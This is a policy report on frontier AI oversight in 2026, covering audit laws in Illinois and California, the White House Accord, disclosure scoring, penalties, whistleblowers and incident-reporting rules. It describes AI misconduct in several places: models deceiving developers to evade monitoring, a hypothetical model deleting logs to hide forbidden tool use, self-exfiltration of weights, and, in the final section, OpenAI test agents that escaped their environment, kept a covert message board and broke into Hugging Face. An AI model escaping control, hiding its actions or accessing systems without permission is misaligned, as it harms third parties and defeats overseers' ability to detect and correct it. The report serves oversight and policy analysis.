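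Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as the near-term goal for the leading companies. By their description, METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to limited assurance, since it covered a single model and relied partly on OpenAI's own answers. METR's later work inside Anthropic, which included staff interviews, looks more like moderate assurance, although readers must take more of it on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

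Price is a weak objection at these levels. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share for the leaders. A bigger problem is that audits go out of date quickly. Developers change models, software and safeguards all the time, so a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the proposal, every finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. The proposal would also combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or accident.

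### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. From January 1, 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large frontier developer, a company must have an independent third party audit its compliance every year. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to National Law Review (2026). The audit report must assess the company's internal controls and say whether the company substantially complies with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

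Because the act makes companies comply with their own frameworks, the auditor can catch a developer that promised a test and never ran it, but has much less basis for criticizing one that never promised the test. Yearly audits are also slow compared with the technology. Claude took over part of Anthropic's research work so quickly in 2026 that an annual report's account of how a company works could be well out of date by the time anyone reads it.

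California has taken almost the reverse approach, regulating auditors without requiring developers to use them. Legislators removed compulsory audits from SB 53 before it passed. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, says in a California State Senate press release that it puts into law a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI.

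AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, which the state must open in 2027. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of AI controls that companies need to comply with California law without registering. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) sets out the main rules for registered auditors:

- They may not take a job where a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
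- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
- Their reports must state the limits of the audit, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and how it should fix any deficiencies.
- They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

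An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier called the Independent Verification Organization. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it can assess AI risks and choose suitable methods for measuring them. It then reports each year on its methods, its governance and any funding that could affect its independence.

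SB 813 gives developers a legal incentive to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit under the bill is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq's article, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This could also encourage companies to buy the least demanding audit that would sway a jury, which makes the independence rules more important. California must also let companies reuse audits commissioned for similar requirements, so an Illinois audit might serve there with some additions.

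Newsom went further on September 18 with an executive order that moved some deadlines up by about a year. He told officials to report by November 16 on whether verification organizations should work inside frontier companies and check their safety frameworks, release reports and risk assessments. On November 18 he proposed measures that included mandatory independent testing, but for now a developer can legally operate in California without an auditor.

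### The White House Accord

No federal rule requires AI companies to undergo audits, but six companies have promised to do so. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to four layers of control. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

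The Accord has no legal force. It says only that putting these steps into law may make sense "over time," as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, which lets the companies set the standards for their own audits. The arrangement may also create antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

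Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the companies promised independent assessments, but the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the Accord is one page long, so anyone can check what it leaves out.

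CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the administration announced when it met the companies again on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee on compliance.

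The dates make the promise easier to check, because by New Year anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. Oddly, though, the auditor is due up to a month before the minimum standards, so at first there may be no agreed standard to audit against. The announcement also doesn't fill Desai's gap. The companies have committed to sending audit reports to the board but not to publishing them, so the public may learn that an audit took place but very little about what it found.

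### Who pays, who accredits and who is qualified

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to go easy on it. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, for example, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from selling it other services than from auditing it. Congress responded to the collapse by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them.

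Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. This nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their independence rules get stricter with the level of assurance. A limited audit requires only that auditors disclose conflicts. For moderate assurance, the audit firm must also earn its revenue from a range of sources, so that losing one client wouldn't ruin it. For high assurance, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. That rule removes the most obvious pressure on auditors, but it requires another funder, such as a government, a foundation or an insurer.

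Brundage leads AVERI, an auditing institute, and several of his co-authors work for organizations that evaluate models, so many of them would gain from a larger market for this work. That is a reason to seek a second opinion on whether private auditors should lead it.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives one, arguing that the government should do the first audits itself. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, it says that no healthy market of private verifiers exists today and that none may ever emerge. Its plan borrows from the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams of supervisors for the largest banks. The shift to private auditors would come in three phases, separately for each area of risk:

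1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. Once officials certify that enough accredited private auditors exist, each developer undergoes one examination by the government and one by an auditor of its choice.
3. Later, the developer chooses one accredited auditor and the government assigns another.

In the third phase, an auditor who goes easy on a client risks having its omissions found by an auditor the government chooses. The government would also keep doing some examinations itself so that its staff can still tell good work from bad.

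ARI separates compliance (whether a company follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). It would let private auditors check compliance but would never delegate the judgment on adequacy, because that means deciding how much risk the public should bear. This is a useful correction to the Illinois law, which mostly covers compliance. But judging adequacy requires federal minimum standards to compare frameworks with, and Congress hasn't passed any.

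The main objection to ARI's position is that governments lack the staff. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly so that safety won't depend entirely on the government's expertise and speed. ARI expects the government to be limited by the volume of work rather than by competence, and asks for dedicated funding and special pay to recruit specialists. The number of examiners needed seems manageable because there are only a handful of companies to examine, but it may be harder to match what those companies pay.

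Private firms also have to find the right people. Desai points out that an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls. She thinks neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Training takes time, so the quickest solution is to put both kinds of specialist on one team. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, and an AI insurance company, AIUC, now jointly offer a product that combines a conventional examination of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

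Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know how frontier developers work have worked for one. California's 12-month rule sensibly excludes people only from auditing matters they were responsible for at the same company, so a former OpenAI engineer could audit Anthropic immediately. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would apply to moves in both directions, which would also discourage auditors from being lenient with a company they hope to join.

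Audit quality can also suffer when buyers can't tell a careful audit from a cheap one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. That risk is most immediate under the Accord, since six companies have to name auditors by the end of December 2026 and California's registration rule doesn't bind anyone until 2029.

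Congress may still make audits compulsory. Crowell & Moring report that it is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers hadn't agreed on which ideas should go into a final law or whether it should override state laws.

### Scoring companies from public documents

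Outsiders can still compare what companies publish with what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric and applies it to the public record of all 16 companies that had signed by 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%. The companies did worst on the promise to protect their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

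A zero on security means that the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria. The company may still protect its weights but keep quiet about its defenses so as not to help attackers. A company can also earn points for a well-written policy that its staff ignore. The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can't verify the security promise, but weak evidence about whether the companies kept it. A moderate-assurance audit could settle much of that question, since the auditor can inspect the defenses and publish a conclusion without describing them.

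The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose, not whether they keep their promises. Its 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, rated 13 developers on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

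The drop of 18 points probably overstates how much companies changed, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and rated some developers for the first time. The ranking is also a poor measure of danger, since IBM's models are well behind the frontier and a company can be completely open about a risky product. The low average is more useful to a government. The disclosure laws require only some of the information the index covers, so companies that comply fully can still leave most of it undisclosed.

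### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Auditors and scorers need a fixed promise to compare with a company's conduct, but companies can change their promises. Since 2023, Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

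Anthropic argued publicly that if one developer stopped while others with weaker safeguards carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also thought it couldn't, on its own, achieve some of the strongest safeguards in the older policy. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of public roadmaps for its safety goals and regular reports on risk.

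The argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by one company wouldn't stop the others. But a pledge to pause is most valuable when competition is close, since a company with a comfortable lead has room to slow down anyway, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue when competition is close. In the company's defense, people are better off knowing that the pledge is gone than relying on one that the company no longer meant to keep.

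An auditor could have found Anthropic compliant both before and after February 24. California's law, already in force by then, doesn't prevent companies from weakening their promises. ARI proposes that the government set minimum standards that never fall below the previous level of safety. A simpler remedy, which needs no new regulator, would be for every audit report to list the promises the company has weakened since the last audit.

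### Penalties, whistleblowers and enforcement

The states and the EU can fine a developer for breaking their disclosure rules, but the amounts are far apart.

| Law | Maximum fine | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
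| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $3 million in Illinois. Such a company takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. In Illinois, a company that skips its audit risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time, roughly the price of a moderate-assurance audit. The fines alone are therefore unlikely to deter a large developer from anything it badly wants to do, though a public finding that it lied about safety could drive away customers and help people who sue it.

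Illinois can fine a developer for failing to file reports, get audited or follow its own framework, and for making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, so someone who suffers harm can't use it to sue. The act exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This is fair to a developer that honestly misjudges its model, but it means the state has to show what people inside the company knew, which published documents rarely reveal. The European Commission can also fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

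Employees may know things that an auditor who samples records could easily miss, such as that a manager overruled the safety team or that a test result was dropped from the final report. Illinois forbids retaliation against covered employees who report either violations of the act or conduct that creates a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic AI risk. It also requires large developers to set up a channel for anonymous reports. Under ARI's plan, a whistleblower's report could trigger a special examination.

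California's SB 53 has similar protections, but only for employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on more general employment law. The act protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. That gap matters now that companies are inviting evaluators in, as the dispute over OpenAI's October firings illustrates. New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final version of its law. In August 2026, the EU extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

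Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. The laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, and the Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model developers only since August 2026. California has been able to enforce SB 53 since January 2026, but no fine under it appears to be public as of early December.

The best-known accusation under the California law shows how hard it could be to prove a violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards against a model with that rating acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models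 that can also work on their own for long periods. Because the two sides disagreed only about what OpenAI had promised, an auditor would have had to interpret the framework before checking compliance. Vague frameworks make such disputes more likely and easier for the company to win.

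## What incident reporting rules capture

Incident reports describe unplanned failures, so they can reveal dangers missed by tests and audits, which look for problems someone thought of in advance. They help with what LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* calls "unknown unknowns", where a model may be dangerous but the regulator has too little information to know it.

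Incident reports are much less useful than testing for estimating how common a problem is. A tester decides how often to run a model and counts every result, while a public office hears only about events that someone noticed, recognized as reportable and decided to report. A low number of reports could mean that models are safe or that companies aren't looking for problems.

### One report from start to finish

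Suppose a developer uses a frontier model to run its data centers, and an engineer tells the model to save electricity. The model gives itself permissions that nobody approved and turns off a ventilation system. A technician faints in the heat and breaks an arm. Because the developer lost control of the model and someone got hurt, all three American state laws would require a report.

The company first has to connect the injury with the model. The site manager may blame a faulty fan and never look at the model's logs. To help prevent this, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other businesses a clear way to report problems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California makes large developers describe how they identify incidents but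 sets no minimum standard. Its reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs will have to report fewer incidents.

Next, the company decides whether the event qualifies. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", and the company's lawyers could argue that the engineer's instruction was too broad and the model merely followed it. If the company doesn't report the event, the state has no record that the question came up. This is probably the most damaging loss of information, because officials can learn whom to call from even a very short report.

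If the company does report, the form in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. A few sentences would be enough. The company wouldn't have to explain how the model got the permissions, whether it hid what it was doing, or whether other sites use the same setup. The company may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

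Staff at the Office of Emergency Services must then judge from those few sentences whether the incident was a local mistake or a sign of a risk at every company that lets a model manage equipment. In *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't authorize the office to order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up report. The state's Department of Justice has general investigative powers, but LawAI proposes also letting the office compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings.

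Finally, other companies need to hear about the failure before it happens to them. The office may send the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but other developers aren't on the list. Starting in January 2027, the public will get an annual report containing only anonymous, combined information. If the office receives only two reports in a year, it can say very little about them without revealing the companies involved. A competitor whose model has the same flaw may therefore learn nothing from the technician's injury unless the developer chooses to talk about it.

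### Definitions and deadlines

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
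- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds deadlines that depend on the kind of harm.

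| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four categories above | The same four | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
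| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | As in California | The Code's normal deadlines |
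| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | As in California | As in California | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action, root cause |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional, though the state can make rules requiring more | Optional | Updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

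The 72-hour limit also appears in Europe's data protection law and a 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a study of reporting systems in other fields. A company can report an incident within three days but can seldom find the cause that quickly. This matters less in the EU, where the company has to keep sending updates. New York and Illinois require companies to report sooner than California does, but don't yet require them to explain the cause.

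The 24-hour rule is also narrower than it looks. It applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already fit one of the four categories. In most cases, this means someone must have been hurt before the 24-hour deadline can apply to a risk of further harm.

Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), only large ones can be fined for not reporting. National Law Review describes the same limit in California.

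### Why most of the American categories require harm

In three of the four categories, a developer has to report only after harm has occurred. The harm is usually physical, though property damage above $1 billion also counts. The categories are limited in this way partly because California's legislators narrowed them to meet opponents' concerns.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend that compulsory reporting start with a narrow set of severe events, because broad or vague rules can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports and make companies less willing to cooperate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed this approach with Sentinel, its system for monitoring medical products, and expanded the criteria as the system matured. An injury is also easier to establish than a danger that caused no harm.

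But these laws set a very high threshold for reporting. If someone used a model's expert help to poison 30 people, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it, because 30 is below the threshold and the model did what its user asked. The developer also wouldn't have to report an autonomous cyberattack that cost $900 million and injured nobody, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

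The deception category doesn't require harm, but the developer has to decide whether the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model deletes log entries to hide that it used a forbidden tool while fixing some software. LawAI thinks no developer can confidently judge whether this meets the standard, and a company that would rather not report can easily conclude that the risk hasn't changed much.

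A rule can be narrow without waiting for harm. LawAI proposes a list of events that developers would have to report as soon as they occur:

- someone accesses, changes or copies the weights of an unreleased model without permission;
- a model gets around its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own;
- a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

Most of these are facts that an investigator can check, so they also meet Gailmard and colleagues' demand for clear criteria. The item on controls probably needs a limit, because models that work on long tasks sometimes evade trivial restrictions, and reporting every case would produce too many reports, which legislators wanted to avoid. LawAI would also let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, so the state wouldn't need a new law for each unforeseen kind of incident.

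### Europe's definition was written for AI systems

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system uses a model, much as a car uses an engine. Legislators originally wrote the act for systems with a particular purpose and added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They never adapted the definition of a serious incident, which still refers only to AI systems.

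The EU's list covers the kinds of harm a faulty product would cause, such as a medical device injuring a patient. But a frontier model can do something alarming before it is part of any product, such as breaking into another company's computers during a test. According to LawAI, the act's reference to serious harm to "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in may not count. American state laws, by contrast, explicitly include intangible property.

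The European Commission has tried to close this gap in its guidelines, which treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Its examples are cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. LawAI finds this interpretation persuasive because the reporting duty is meant to keep the AI Office informed about systemic risks. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts or makes clear how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

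Companies can also disagree about which models the act covers. It applies to models on the EU market, but it is unclear whether it covers models that a developer only uses internally. LawAI argues that if at least one marketed model contributed to an incident, the report should cover every model that played a significant part. OpenAI reported the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face to the AI Office. LawAI thinks these legal doubts may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report an earlier incident in May.

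### A foreign state steals a model's weights

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government copy the weights of a frontier model. The developer is a large American company that sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. It discovers the theft within days. Nobody is hurt, and there is no sign yet that the thieves have used the model.

SB 53 mentions the theft of model weights but requires a report only if it results in death or bodily injury. The category for models that deceive their developers doesn't apply either, because this model didn't. That leaves property damage, since the weights might well be worth more than $1 billion. However, the damage has to come from a model that helps with a weapon, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and here people stole the weights. It is also unclear whether the company has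 lost property if it still has its own copy. A fall in the company's value wouldn't count, because the California State Assembly's analysis excludes losses in the value of equity. The company therefore doesn't have to report the theft to California.

The result is the same in New York and Illinois, because their faster deadlines apply only to incidents that must be reported. In all three states, the company could lawfully keep quiet, but if it publicly claimed that its weights were secure, it could violate the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

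In the EU, the company would have five days to notify the AI Office, because copying a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. A developer that hadn't signed the Code could argue that the act's own definition doesn't cover the theft, and the Commission might have to defend its interpretation in court. The duty would also be less certain if the stolen model were unreleased, even though a foreign government may want a company's newest model most.

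EU regulators could therefore learn of a theft from an American company that officials in California, New York and Illinois never hear about. The company might well call the FBI, but none of the three state laws would require it to. Its competitors might not find out either, even if the same hackers were using the same method against them.

Suppose that six months later someone uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital, and patients die. The theft has now resulted in deaths, so the company must report it in all three states. But the company would first have to find out that the attackers used its model, which is hard when the copy runs on someone else's computers. Officials would also have lost six months in which they could have warned likely targets.

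If the model had instead tricked the company's monitoring and copied its own weights to an outside server, the company might have to report that immediately as deception. On this point, the state laws are stricter about a model escaping than about a hostile government stealing one.

### Lessons from aviation and medicine

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

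The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976, and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who send them and removes names before sharing anything. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine them or suspend their license, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture.

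Drug manufacturers have to report harmful reactions to the FDA, while doctors and patients can choose to. Most reactions still go unreported. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not thought of the event as something they should report.

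These figures don't predict how AI developers will behave. A few companies with automated logs could report a larger share of incidents than thousands of busy hospital wards, but they also have more to lose from each report. The figures do show that a year without reports would prove little about how often incidents occur. If incidents occur at random at an average rate of three a year, the chance of a year without one is about 5% (e^−3). So even if companies report every incident, a year with no reports is reasonably consistent with any rate up to about three a year. If they report only 14% of incidents, that limit rises to about 21 a year (3/0.14).

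Counts are also hard to compare without knowing how much people use each model. Suppose one developer reports 12 incidents from 3 billion agent tasks and another reports 4 from 200 million. The second developer's incident rate is five times the first's, at 20 per billion tasks compared with 4. Gailmard and colleagues list missing usage data as one of the main unsolved problems in AI incident reporting, and the state forms have no field for it.

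Several features of the older systems would be easy to copy. All eleven American systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public some access to their data, and the aviation system publishes anonymous accounts of individual events, which are far more useful to an engineer than yearly totals. Outside researchers can also find problems that the authorities miss. In a project called RADAR, academics identified harmful reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that neither clinical trials nor ordinary reporting had revealed. The federal cybersecurity agency has warned more than 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems, but no state AI office is required to give developers such warnings.

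Anonymity is harder to protect in frontier AI than in aviation. There are many thousands of airline pilots, but if only a handful of companies train frontier models, competitors will often guess whose model a report describes. The statistical methods that work for drug safety reports also need many similar cases. Catastrophic AI incidents should be rare, and a developer may replace a model before anyone has collected enough reports about it to see a pattern. Investigators will therefore need to learn as much as possible from each incident, so the brevity of the state reporting forms is a serious weakness.

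### Near misses and protection for those who report

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A United flight's near miss in 1974 revealed the same fault as the TWA crash without killing anyone. The state laws have no general category for near misses, and it is unclear whether the EU's rules include them. LawAI thinks the EU's rules should include a near miss when it shows that a model poses a materially greater systemic risk.

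Requiring companies to report near misses could produce too many reports. If every agent decision that Anthropic's monitor blocked counted as a near miss, that company alone would have filed at least 21,000 reports in August 2026. A reasonable rule might count only cases in which a model got past at least one safeguard, but another safeguard or luck prevented serious harm.

LawAI suggests a different limit for California, under which developers would report near misses and other incidents that they believe matter for public safety, public health or national security. A company would know what it had to report, because the test is its own belief. But a prosecutor would have to prove what the company believed, so the rule would mostly work for companies that already want to cooperate. It would work best as an addition to a list of observable events.

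A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people for what they voluntarily reveal, as long as they meet certain conditions. One might be necessary because a company can otherwise expect to lose less money by hiding a violation than by reporting it. Suppose a company discovers that it broke its own safety framework, and the fine is $1 million. If it reports the violation, it has a 50% chance of being fined, an expected cost of $500,000. If it hides the violation, it has a 5% chance of being caught and paying $2 million for the violation and the cover-up, an expected cost of $100,000. A safe harbor would remove the fine for reporting, making it cheaper than hiding.

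The three states keep incident reports out of public records requests, but their reporting rules don't protect a company from fines or lawsuits over what it reports. Under the EU's Code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the company could still be fined. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could at least promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring them rather than punishing them.

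A careless company could use a report to escape the consequences of its conduct, so Gailmard and colleagues would deny protection in cases of willful negligence or misconduct. Aviation's exclusion of accidents from protection is also worth copying, because companies most need an incentive to report when nothing visible has happened and they could easily stay silent. After serious harm, the state is more likely to find out anyway, and victims should still be able to sue.

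### Open models and agents outside the largest developers

Developers can usually monitor a model that runs on their own computers. But once they publish its weights, anyone can run it, and they may never hear about an incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) gives a worrying example from June 2026. Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads between devices, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread.

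If a criminal released such a worm, the state laws would probably not lead to a report. The models might be well below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and even a developer above the threshold can't report an attack it doesn't know about. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require them to.

LawAI's proposal would require frontier developers to report incidents with any of their general-purpose models, including small ones and those still in training. A company could not avoid reporting an incident because the dangerous model was cheap to train. The requirement wouldn't cover companies that have never trained a frontier model, or businesses that build agents from someone else's model. According to Matias and Zhang, hundreds of thousands of agent tools were available by early 2026, and about half of the downloaded ones were designed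 to work in unconstrained environments.

Matias and Zhang want to base the rules on how independently an AI system acts, where people use it and what tools it has, and to collect reports from everyone involved in deploying it. This approach fits the danger better than a computing threshold does, but it would involve many more companies, most of which couldn't tell whether a failure came from the model, their own software or a user's mistake. Gailmard and colleagues would partly solve this by requiring core developers to report and letting downstream businesses and users report voluntarily, through existing systems where possible. A hospital would report a faulty AI device to the FDA, for example, and an airline would use the aviation system. If the same model failed in a hospital and in a cockpit, each agency would see only one unexplained event, so the agencies would have to compare their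 reports.

### Sharing reports across borders

A frontier model is usually available in many countries, but each law sends reports to its own office. California's office may share reports with the federal government, but LawAI considers its power to share them with other states only arguable. New York's office can share reports with other governmental entities at its discretion. Sharing matters little when a developer has to report the same event to all three states, but it matters more when only one office knows about the event.

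A federal reporting rule could reduce the information some states receive. The California, New York and Illinois laws all let developers comply by following a federal rule that the state has accepted as equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California and Illinois can accept a federal rule that doesn't require any report to the state.

Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets European regulators share confidential information with regulators elsewhere, including the United States, if they have an agreement that protects it. In the theft example, this might be the only official way for an American regulator to learn what happened, unless the company volunteers the information. Sharing works better when both sides define an incident the same way, and OpenAI has called for common global standards. The EU's report format is a better starting point than the American ones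 because it includes the chain of events and the root cause, but the EU's definition of an incident would need to be clearer first.

The United States and China have a different reason to exchange information, which is to avoid mistaking accidents for attacks. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network during a test that went wrong, China might think the US government had done it deliberately. A quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation. But the US government could give one only if the company had told it about the incident, and state law might not require a report if nobody was hurt. The channel would be much less useful if model weights were stolen, because the other government might be responsible for the theft.

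## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents as a test of the three measures

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got out of their training or testing environments and entered other organizations' computer systems, though nobody had told them to. By then, reporting rules were in force in California and the EU, developers were publishing system cards, and third parties were testing some of the same models. The intrusions are therefore a first chance to see which of the three measures reveals a serious failure, and how soon.

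### The Hugging Face breach by date

The best-documented case began when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
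|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents, the first entry on an improvised message board |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices the messages and some unauthorized internet access |
| July 4–5 | Agents overload an internal service; security staff repair it, which also erases the message board, and testing resumes |
| July 8 | Agents start a new message board |
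| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, run programs on dozens of its servers and obtain a limited amount of private data |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public about the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity on its own systems, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish a separate one |

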